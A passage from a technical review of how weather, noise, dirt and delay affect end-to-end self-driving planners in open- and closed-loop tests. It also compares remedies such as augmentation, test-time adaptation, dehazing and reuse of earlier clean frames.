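Lambertenghi and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they compare different corruptions on the same driving network. For each camera corruption, they list how much the network's output changed and at which strength, out of up to five, the car stopped completing its run. Six corruptions with an average squared error above 1 caused failures from the second or third strength. With six others that had smaller errors, the car still finished at the third or fourth strength. For a single network, then, the open-loop error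 seems to indicate which corruptions will cause a failure.

### Attacks, noise and delay

Several closed-loop tests degrade images in ways unrelated to weather. *RobustE2E* tested weather and blur only in open loop, and used adversarial noise for its closed-loop case studies. The researchers computed the noise on nuScenes images and added it to ST-P3's four camera views in CARLA. Over six experiments on long and short routes in one town, the average driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between experiments. In one run, the car swerved into an oncoming vehicle.

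The routes did include CARLA's own weather, set to clear noon, hard rain at night or a wet, cloudy sunset. The paper doesn't separate the results by weather, but the high score without the attack limits how much harm the rain can have done. If the six experiments covered both route lengths in each setting, the two in hard rain must have averaged at least 64, even if ST-P3 scored 100 in the other four.

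The researchers conclude that a complete driving system amplifies the weaknesses of its model. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because a fall in driving score and a rise in L2 error have no common scale. In their second case study, tiny adversarial changes made a small robot car veer off course in a test area of about six square metres, but the car ran a much simpler network, and the paper gives no scores for it. *AD²* (2026) includes blur in closed-loop tests of TransFuser and another planner, InterFuser, but again as a deliberate attack.

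Random noise is closer to an ordinary sensor fault. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* tested five planners on ten Bench2Drive routes with level 5 Gaussian noise. The table shows results without the paper's adaptation method.

| Planner | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noise | Routes with a collision, clean | Routes with a collision, noise |
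|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 20% | 40% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 20% | 80% |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 30% | 70% |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 50% | 70% |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 60% | 70% |

Noise lowers the scores of all five planners, by 21 points on average. SparseDriveV2 loses half its score and falls from second place to fourth, while TCP-traj rises from last place to second because it loses only 2 points. Across all five planners, the number of drives with a collision rises from 18 to 33 out of 50.

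The results for individual planners are uncertain, because one route dropping from a perfect score to zero lowers a planner's average by 10 points. The paper reports its results as averages over three runs, but every success and collision rate here is a multiple of 10%, which suggests a single run. Even if every change in collisions went in the same direction, an exact McNemar test would give p = 0.03 for SparseDriveV2, 0.13 for TransFuser++, and higher values for the other three planners. The evidence that strong noise harms closed-loop driving is fairly good, but the ranking of the planners could easily change with other routes.

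The paper's open-loop noise tests cover different planners from the closed-loop tests, except for UniAD. UniAD appears in only one closed-loop example, where it sideswipes a car that cuts in. The results therefore can't show whether the planners that lose the most performance in open loop also lose the most in closed loop.

Bench2Drive-Robust, a benchmark from May 2026, covers camera-stream failures, errors in the ego state and delayed control, all of which can occur in clear weather. Fu and colleagues describe it as a closed-loop test of released planners under deployment conditions.

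Delay alone can severely degrade a planner's driving. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) delayed their own planner's commands on Bench2Drive, with 660 drives for each setting. The driving score fell from 80.3 in normal operation to 50.2 with a half-second delay and 11.3 with a one-second delay. At 10 metres per second, a half-second delay means the car travels 5 metres before it responds to what the camera saw. In the heading example, a delay of more than about 0.55 seconds would make the car overshoot the middle of the lane and weave. A program that cleans up foggy images could therefore harm driving more than the fog does if it runs too slowly.

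### Fog and rain in CARLA

CARLA can render fog, rain, wet roads and darkness as part of the scene. Its fog thickens with distance and stays consistent as the car moves, unlike a uniform layer of fog added to a recorded image. But the weather settings change only the camera images. Tyres grip a wet road as well as a dry one, and the LiDAR works as if the air were clear.

*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used this weather to test four planners in work zones, where cones and barriers change the usual lanes. Two are versions of the paper's own planner, BF++, and the others are SimLingo and TransFuser++. The table gives their driving scores over 211 routes.

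| Planner | Clear day | Fog at dusk | Storm at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF++, camera and LiDAR | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| BF++, camera only | 65.8 | 64.1 | 59.0 |
| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 |

The losses are small compared with those under level 5 noise. In the storm, the two versions of BF++ lose 6 to 7 points and SimLingo loses 2. SimLingo loses almost nothing in fog. TransFuser++ scores slightly higher in bad weather, but it completes only half of the average route and drives so poorly in clear conditions that its scores are a poor measure of weather's effect.

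There are about 70 routes for each condition, so a single route can change the average by up to 1.4 points. Sahu and colleagues give no measure of spread for these scores. They also changed the lighting along with the weather, so the 7 points that camera-only BF++ loses may be due to darkness as much as rain. The three sets of routes aren't perfectly matched either. For 180 of the 211 routes, every scenario appears in all three conditions, but the other 31 can't be divided evenly among the three.

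Two features of the test probably make bad weather seem less harmful than it would be on a road. First, a separate LiDAR scanner controls the speed of both versions of BF++ and stops the car when something is in its way. Since CARLA's fog doesn't affect LiDAR, the car can still brake for a barrier that the planner fails to detect. Second, BF++ trained on images with heavy rain and darkness, and SimLingo probably also trained in varied CARLA weather. SimLingo lost 20 points with Gaussian noise on the ten Bench2Drive routes, which is consistent with it having trained less on noise than on rain.

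The work zones seem to be harder for the planners than the weather. SimLingo scored 89.0 on the ten Bench2Drive routes with clean images but 60.1 in work zones on a clear day, and TransFuser++ scored 73.4 and 25.2. The comparison is rough because the routes also differ in other ways.

CILRS, an older camera-only planner, did much worse in CARLA's heavy fog. In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026), it succeeded on 52.4% of drives in its training town and 48.2% in an unfamiliar one. When the researchers added thermal-camera data to its images, without retraining it, the rates rose to 96.5% and 93.8%, so the fog must have caused most of the failures.

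Outside these CARLA tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran closed-loop tests with raindrops, mud, sunlight and wet ground. A fine-tuned network completed every run, while the same network without fine-tuning failed most of them. The effect of bad weather evidently depends heavily on a planner's training data, which could explain why CILRS fails in half its drives while the fog barely affects SimLingo.

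None of these closed-loop weather tests includes snow, the most damaging corruption in the open-loop studies, and CARLA has no setting for it. The tests also leave out UniAD, VAD, AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive, so there is no closed-loop check on the large differences between those planners in simulated fog and snow. Running one planner with the same simulated snow in open-loop and closed-loop tests would be a useful start. Fu and colleagues already have most of the software for this. Their code can add fog, rain and snow to images and runs three planners on Bench2Drive, but they leave closed-loop robustness tests to future work.

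## Ways to reduce the degradation

Planners trained on rain and darkness lost little performance in CARLA's bad weather, so training on corrupted images is an obvious remedy. Engineers can also let a planner adapt while the car drives, restore its images before it plans, or replace a bad image with an earlier clean one. Researchers have tested all four approaches, mostly in open loop.

### Training on corrupted images

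Fu and colleagues trained two versions of a diffusion planner based on ReCogDrive to imitate human drivers. One was trained only on clean images, while the other was trained with augmentation, using equal shares of clean images, images blurred with a radius of 4 pixels, and images dimmed to half their normal brightness. Augmentation cut the planner's average drop in score under the same blur and dimming from 2.20 PDMS points to 0.38. The score on clean images barely changed (86.7 without augmentation, 86.8 with it).

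Most of the benefit came from the blurred images. A planner trained on only clean and blurred images also had an average loss of 0.38 under the two corruptions, though its clean score was 0.41 points lower. Training with dimming but no blur gave an average loss of 1.36.

Augmentation helped much less with unfamiliar corruptions. In one training run, the average loss under motion blur, JPEG compression and noise fell by 0.61 points, but almost all of the improvement came from motion blur, which resembles the blur used in training. The table shows how many PDMS points the planners lose under corruption, measured after a later stage of reinforcement learning. DriveBase is the planner with augmentation, and DriveBase+ also has a larger vision-language model that trained on the corrupted images.

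| Corruption | No augmentation | DriveBase | DriveBase+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (in training) | 4.42 | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| Dimming (in training) | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Motion blur | 2.82 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 1.33 | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| Noise | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Fog | 2.63 | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Rain | 2.15 | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| Snow | 5.30 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Overexposure | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

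Snow, the most harmful corruption in the table, degrades DriveBase+ almost as much as it degrades the planner without augmentation. Augmentation makes fog somewhat less harmful, possibly because fog, like blur, removes fine detail, whereas snow adds bright specks that neither blur nor dimming imitates.

Adding simulated snow to the training images would probably raise a planner's score in simulated snow. But if the benchmark used the same overlay, the planner could learn to ignore that pattern of specks without driving better in a real snowstorm. Training on simulated snowfall did help LiDAR detectors in real snow, but there is much less evidence that it helps planners. When Fu and colleagues trained the nuScenes planner OpenDriveVLA with blur and dimming, its L2 error on real night scenes was lower in both training runs. On corrupted images, the benefit was only half a centimetre.

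#### Stronger corruption than in training

The benefit extends to stronger versions of the corruptions used in training. In one training run, the planner without augmentation lost 12.4 points at a blur radius of 6 pixels, while DriveBase lost 5.5, although it had trained only on a radius of 4. At a quarter of the normal brightness, they lost 2.0 and 1.6 points, respectively. Under very mild dimming, neither planner lost more than about a tenth of a point.

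DriveBase's vision-language model stays frozen during training, so only the planning stage can learn to handle the altered features. For DriveBase+, Fu and colleagues added three epochs in which they trained the vision-language model too. They varied the training images separately from whether the model was frozen. The table shows the average loss under strong blur (radius 6) and strong dimming (a quarter of normal brightness).

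| Vision-language model | Clean images in the added epochs | Blur and dimming in the added epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| Trained | 2.27 | 1.31 |

Further training on corrupted images made the vision-language model more robust, while training on clean images alone made it more fragile. All four versions of the model had already trained on blur and dimming beforehand. After the further training on corrupted images, blur changed the model's features about 4% less than before, and dimming about 5% less.

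When the researchers added motion blur, compression and noise to the extra epochs, the average loss in fog, rain, snow and overexposure fell by another 0.31 points, even though the training images included none of those four conditions. A wider mix of corruptions may therefore help with weather, but the gain is small compared with the five points lost in snow.

#### Reinforcement learning after augmentation

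Reinforcement learning weakens part of this robustness. For each scene, the planner generates eight plans, a scoring function based on PDMS rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This stage uses only clean images. It raised the average loss under the blur and dimming that the planner had been trained on from 0.38 to 0.84 points.

Under blur, the planner made more progress but left less room for other road users and caused more collisions. It had apparently learned to drive more assertively on clean images and continued to do so under blur. Its score on blurred images still rose from 86.3 to 89.7, because reinforcement learning improved its driving overall. The planner trained without augmentation scored 86.6 on blurred images after reinforcement learning, so most of the benefit of augmentation remained.

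Using corrupted images during reinforcement learning might prevent the erosion, but the results depend on the method. When Fu and colleagues sometimes replaced a clean scene with a corrupted one, the planner without earlier augmentation became more robust, but the loss under blur and dimming more than doubled for the planner with earlier augmentation, as measured on a separate set of development scenes.

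Another version, RA-GRPO, generates half the plans from the clean image and half from the corrupted one, then trains the planner to produce the best clean plan when it receives the corrupted image. It reduced the average loss to 0.19 points without significantly changing the clean score. However, successive plans became less consistent, with extended comfort falling from 24.6 to 15.2.

These results support Fu and colleagues' recommendation to add corrupted images before reinforcement learning. They do not show that reinforcement learning harms robustness in general, because Qwen-Drive's average loss fell by about a point after reinforcement learning, while NoRD's rose by about half a point.

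#### Training without corrupted images

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, try to make a planner more robust without imitating a particular corruption. Their method stores a set of learned vectors, each paired with a human trajectory, in groups such as left turns and right turns. For a new scene, it assigns the planner's own feature vector, e, to one of the groups, then predicts a trajectory with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives more weight to similar examples:

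p = w̄ + K(e, B) · K(B, B)⁻¹ · (W − w̄)

Here B contains the stored vectors in the group, W contains their trajectories, and w̄ is the average trajectory. K measures how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian process also gives a variance, which is high when the scene resembles none of the stored examples.

Yasarla and colleagues then fine-tune the original planner to match these predictions. The car can run the fine-tuned planner alone, so the method adds no computing time on the road. They tested this planner in unfamiliar cities and on degraded images, including low light and motion blur, and report that it generalizes better than the original. The stored examples could still cause errors if snow made the features of a left turn resemble those of a straight road. The variance might then stay low, because the features would match a familiar example.

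### Adapting the planner during the drive

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained planner while it is in use, without labelled data. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* introduces P²-TTA, a method that needs neither corrupted training images nor advance knowledge of the weather. It changes only the scale and offset values in selected normalization layers. The paper reports that these values make up 0.11% of a planner's parameters on average, but the parameter counts it lists work out to about 0.01%.

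For each new frame, P²-TTA first measures how uncertain the perception outputs are. If the network gives an object class a probability q, its entropy is

H(q) = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q)

For a two-class prediction, entropy is 0.69 when the network gives one class a probability of 0.5 and 0.33 when it gives that class 0.9, so lowering the average entropy makes the network more confident. Confidence alone is a risky goal because the network could become certain that a faint pedestrian is part of the background.

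The second signal compares an earlier plan with what the car then did. The software reruns the planner on the previous frame and calculates the squared distance between the planner's predicted position for the present moment and the car's measured position. It adds this squared distance to the average entropy and calculates a small parameter change that should lower the total.

Two safeguards limit the change. First, the software keeps a running average of past parameter values and doesn't let any new value differ from it by more than 0.005. The average moves a fifth of the way towards each new value, so a parameter can drift by at most 0.001 per frame after the first, or 0.044 in total over the roughly 40 frames of a nuScenes scene. Second, the software reruns the previous frame with the new values and keeps them only if the predicted position gets closer to the measured one. At the end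 of each scene, it restores the original parameters.

#### Recovery in fog and snow

The tests ran six planners on nuScenes data with level 5 corruptions. Averaged over the planners, P²-TTA removed 58% of the added L2 error in fog, 26% in snow and 25% under excess brightness. It also removed 23% of the added collisions in fog, 20% in snow and 32% under excess brightness.

The recovery rate in fog is high partly because fog adds little error. DiffusionDrive recovers 80% because its error falls by 4 of the 5 centimetres that fog added. The method removes more error in snow despite the lower recovery rate there, with a median reduction across the six planners of 7 centimetres, compared with 2.5 in fog. DiffusionDrive's error in snow still falls only from 1.03 to 0.94 metres, compared with 0.57 on clean images.

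On NAVSIM, where the method can make only one update per scene, it recovered an average of 9.3% of the PDMS lost to strong noise. Excluding one planner whose loss was very small, the average is 5.9%.

Adaptation also takes time. Under noise, the three planners with frame-by-frame results showed no recovery in the first five frames of a scene (about 2.5 seconds). UniAD's recovery then rose from 17% in the next five frames to 27% in frames 31 to 35. The method is therefore unlikely to help with a sudden problem, such as glare at a tunnel exit.

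It also needs an accurate position. With motion blur, GPS errors of 1 metre and heading errors of 2 degrees, it removed 57.5% of UniAD's added L2 error. When the blur was stronger and the GPS and heading errors rose to 2 metres and 5 degrees, it removed 3.9%.

#### When the planner is driving

In the nuScenes tests, the measured position is where a human drove, so the second signal gives the planner a delayed correction from a competent driver. This may explain why adaptation also lowered the L2 error on clean images, by an average of 1.9% across five planners.

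If the planner controls the car, the measured position mostly shows where the planner steered. In the earlier example, fog makes it aim 1 degree too far left at 10 metres per second. On a recording of a human driving, its predicted position half a second later is 9 centimetres from where the human went, and P²-TTA can correct the error. When the planner drives, the car follows the plan, so the predicted and measured positions agree although both are 9 centimetres too far left. Any remaining difference between them comes mostly from the controller's error in following the plan and the effect of newer plans.

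The test that decides whether to keep an update also compares plans with the human's motion, so it loses most of its value too. The method would make more sense if the planner ran in the background while a human drove, or if it learned from moments when a supervising driver took over. Perception entropy would still be available when the planner drives. In a UniAD experiment without the motion term in the training signal, entropy removed 19% of the added collisions but only 1% of the added L2 error. The update test in that experiment still used the human's motion.

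The closed-loop results are better than expected from this reasoning, but they are weak evidence. With strong noise on ten Bench2Drive routes, adaptation raised the driving scores of all five planners by 4 to 9 points and reduced drives with a collision from 33 to 28 out of 50. However, where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted driving score, which favours configurations that scored well by chance. The planner TCP-traj even scored higher with noise and adaptation (56.0) than on clean images (54.6). Choosing the configuration before testing it on new routes would give a fairer estimate.

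#### Learning from another sensor

Liao and colleagues train RoboDriveVLM by distillation, using one set of outputs as the training target for another to transfer information between the planner's sensors. The method therefore doesn't need a human to have driven the car, but at least one sensor must still provide useful data. Fog that degrades both the camera and LiDAR could give the planner poor targets.

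The method also adapts on 32 test samples before the evaluation begins. This gives it a considerable advantage over P²-TTA, which starts each nuScenes scene with the original parameters. A car entering a snowstorm would have to collect such samples while driving through it.

The adaptation lowers RoboDriveVLM's collision rate in most conditions but slightly raises its L2 error. This could still be an overall improvement, since a plan can be safer even if it differs more from the human driver's path. In hard darkness, where the planner most needs improvement, adaptation barely reduces its error.

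### Restoring the image

Image restoration leaves the planner unchanged and tries to remove the corruption from its input. For fog, Guo and Song used the dark channel prior, a dehazing method that relies on a regularity in clear outdoor photographs: most small patches contain a pixel that is nearly black in at least one colour channel. Fog brightens that pixel by adding airlight. If its original brightness was close to zero, the scattering equation gives the transmission

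t = 1 − I_min / A

where I_min is the darkest value in the patch and A is the brightness of the fog. The software can then solve for the original brightness of every pixel:

J = (I − A) / t + A

In the earlier example of a car 30 metres ahead, t was 0.17, so the software multiplies both the remaining contrast and the camera's noise by about six. At 60 metres, only two grey levels of contrast remain, which leaves little to restore.

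Dehazing lowered AutoVLA's collision rate in fog from 20.2% to 15.8% on the 600 HIDE scenes that Guo and Song used for development. This is a favourable test because the simulated fog follows the equation that the dehazing software solves. On the held-out scenes, fog had not significantly raised either planner's collision rate, so those scenes can't confirm the benefit.

#### Covered objects

Dehazing works because some light from a car in fog still reaches the camera. Thick dirt on the lens or fully saturated glare leaves no trace of the car in the affected part of the image. Software can fill that area with plausible content, such as road, but it can't determine from one image whether a car or pedestrian was there.

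The table shows collision rates on the held-out scenes with clean images and with simulated dirt over the hazard. MoCE-IR and AdaIR are neural networks that remove several kinds of image degradation. Inpainting extends the surroundings into the damaged area. These three methods fill in the scene using only the current image, while ProPainter (a network that fills gaps in video), frame freeze and TRF-G also use an earlier, clean frame.

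| Repair | AutoVLA, clean | AutoVLA, dirt | Qwen-Drive, clean | Qwen-Drive, dirt | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 25.6% | 5.2% | 13.4% | – |
| Dark channel prior | 19.3% | 25.4% | 3.5% | 11.5% | 246 ms, CPU |
| MoCE-IR | 20.0% | 26.2% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 194 ms, GPU |
| AdaIR | 20.3% | 26.1% | 4.5% | 11.5% | 214 ms, GPU |
| Inpainting | 21.0% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 10.0% | 183 ms, CPU |
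| ProPainter | 20.8% | 24.2% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 209 ms, GPU |
| Frame freeze | 21.2% | 23.3% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 68 ms, CPU |
| TRF-G | 20.7% | 21.5% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 127 ms, CPU |

No restoration method that uses only the current image significantly lowers AutoVLA's collision rate, which fits the argument that restoration can't recover a hidden object. Flare7K++, a network designed to remove lens flare, doesn't help either planner even when the problem is glare.

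Qwen-Drive's results are harder to explain. Inpainting can't restore the hazard to the image, yet it lowers the collision rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, which is more than half of the improvement from TRF-G. Dehazing also lowers the collision rate on clean images, from 5.2% to 3.5%. Some repairs may therefore make Qwen-Drive more cautious, or remove a distracting dark patch, without giving it new information about the road. Repeating the repairs on scenes without a hazard and measuring the distance covered by the planned path would help separate these effects.

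### Reusing the last clean frame

A hazard that dirt now covers may still be visible in an earlier frame, so Guo and Song's temporal reference fill (TRF) method stores the last clean frame from each camera as a reference.

TRF looks for damage by dividing the image into blocks, each about a fortieth of the image width. It flags a block as overexposed if more than half of its pixels are nearly white now but fewer than a fifth were in the reference. It also flags a block if its texture, measured by the average change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, has fallen below 35% of the reference value. The texture test skips areas that were already smooth, such as the sky. TRF then ignores damaged areas smaller than 1% of the image.

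If the damage covers a quarter of the image or less, TRF warps the reference frame to fit the current view and fills the damaged area with the matching part. For larger damage, TRF gives the planner the entire reference frame, because a large patch from another viewpoint would leave visible seams.

TRF-G is a later version that skips the warping, which had stretched nearby objects and led to more collisions. It also sends an image to the dehazing software if the detector flags more than half of the image and less than a tenth of the flagged area is newly overexposed.

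On the held-out scenes, TRF-G lowered Qwen-Drive's collision rate under dirt from 13.4% to 7.3%, and AutoVLA's from 25.6% to 21.5%. Frame freeze, which replaces the whole frame whenever the detector flags anything, did about as well as TRF-G for Qwen-Drive under dirt but led to significantly more collisions on clean images. The similar results under dirt are to be expected, because the detector flags an average of 33% of a dirty frame, so TRF-G would also replace the whole frame in many scenes.

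#### The age of the reference

A stored frame shows where things were when it was captured, which in these tests was always two seconds earlier. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 20 metres in that time, so a stopped truck now 20 metres ahead appears 40 metres away in the stored frame. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves nearly 3 metres, enough to step from the pavement into a lane that the stored frame shows as empty.

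The HIDE scenes make this problem look smaller than it would be in faster traffic. In the original set, the car's median speed is 1.9 metres per second, and the car is stationary in over a third of the scenes. At such low speeds, an old image of the vehicle in front is almost as good as a new one. Separate results for faster driving would show how much of the benefit remains.

TRF can also make a careful planner less cautious. Qwen-Drive normally plans a shorter distance when dirt covers the hazard. On the original scenes, TRF added a metre back to its plans, and its collision rate rose from 3.3% to 4.2%, though the increase could be due to chance. If the reference is out of date, the shorter plan may be safer.

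Mud can stay on a lens for much longer than two seconds, but Guo and Song set no maximum age for the reference. In their proposed version for a real car, the software stores a new reference only when the detector flags nothing. But even on clean images, the detector flagged more than 2% of the area in 60% of frames, mostly because the view had changed. As the car moves, the old reference would differ more and more from the current view, so the detector might keep flagging clean images and the software might never update the reference. Guo and Song didn't test this, because they supplied the reference directly in their experiments.

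#### Persistent fog

TRF fails in fog that lasts for minutes because every recent frame is foggy. If the reference and the current image have equally little texture, the detector finds no damage, so TRF passes the foggy image to the planner and stores it as the new clean reference.

The dehazing step in TRF-G doesn't solve this, since it depends on the same detector. If fog thickens gradually, each frame could be too similar to the last reference to trigger dehazing. On the original scenes, TRF lowered Qwen-Drive's collision rate in fog from 11.7% to 4.0%, but this improvement probably required a reference clearer than the current image, as when a car has just entered a fog bank. Measuring contrast or visibility directly would trigger dehazing more reliably than comparing the image with an earlier frame.

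### Assumptions, costs and computing time

The table compares the remedies that have results on clean images. The times come from different hardware, so only large differences mean much.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Effect on clean images | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with blur and dimming | Training includes a similar corruption | No significant change in PDMS | None |
| P²-TTA | A competent driver controls the car, and its measured position is accurate | L2 error falls by 1.9% on average | 8 to 47 ms per frame, GPU |
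| Dehazing | The object still leaves a trace in the image | Fewer collisions for Qwen-Drive, no significant change for AutoVLA | 246 ms per image, CPU |
| Learned restoration (AdaIR, MoCE-IR) | The object still leaves a trace in the image | No significant change in collisions | 194 to 214 ms per image, GPU |
| TRF-G | A recent clean frame exists, and little has moved since | No significant change in collisions | 127 ms per image, CPU |

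Augmentation is the easiest of these methods to justify for blur and dimming, because all the extra work happens before the car is on the road. One imitation training run took Fu and colleagues 25 to 28 hours on a single GPU. But engineers have to choose the corruptions in advance, and the blur and dimming that Fu and colleagues chose barely helped with snow.

The image repairs delay every plan, and planners often use several cameras. AutoVLA uses three, so TRF-G would need about 380 milliseconds on one processor core to repair each set of images. With a core for each camera, the delay would be closer to 127 milliseconds, and a car at 10 metres per second would travel 1.3 metres in that time. AutoVLA itself took about 1.5 seconds per frame in tests by Fu and colleagues, so the repair would add relatively little to its delay, but with a faster planner the repair could take longer than the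 planning.

Augmentation and TRF-G could work together, since augmentation helps the planner use a poor image and TRF-G supplies what the image has lost. AutoVLA would be a good planner for testing the combination. Fu and colleagues trained a simpler version of it with blur and dimming, which cut its average loss under those corruptions from 2.03 to 0.72 points. Guo and Song tested their repairs on the released model. Running the augmented and ordinary versions on the HIDE scenes, each with and without TRF-G, would show whether the benefits add up.
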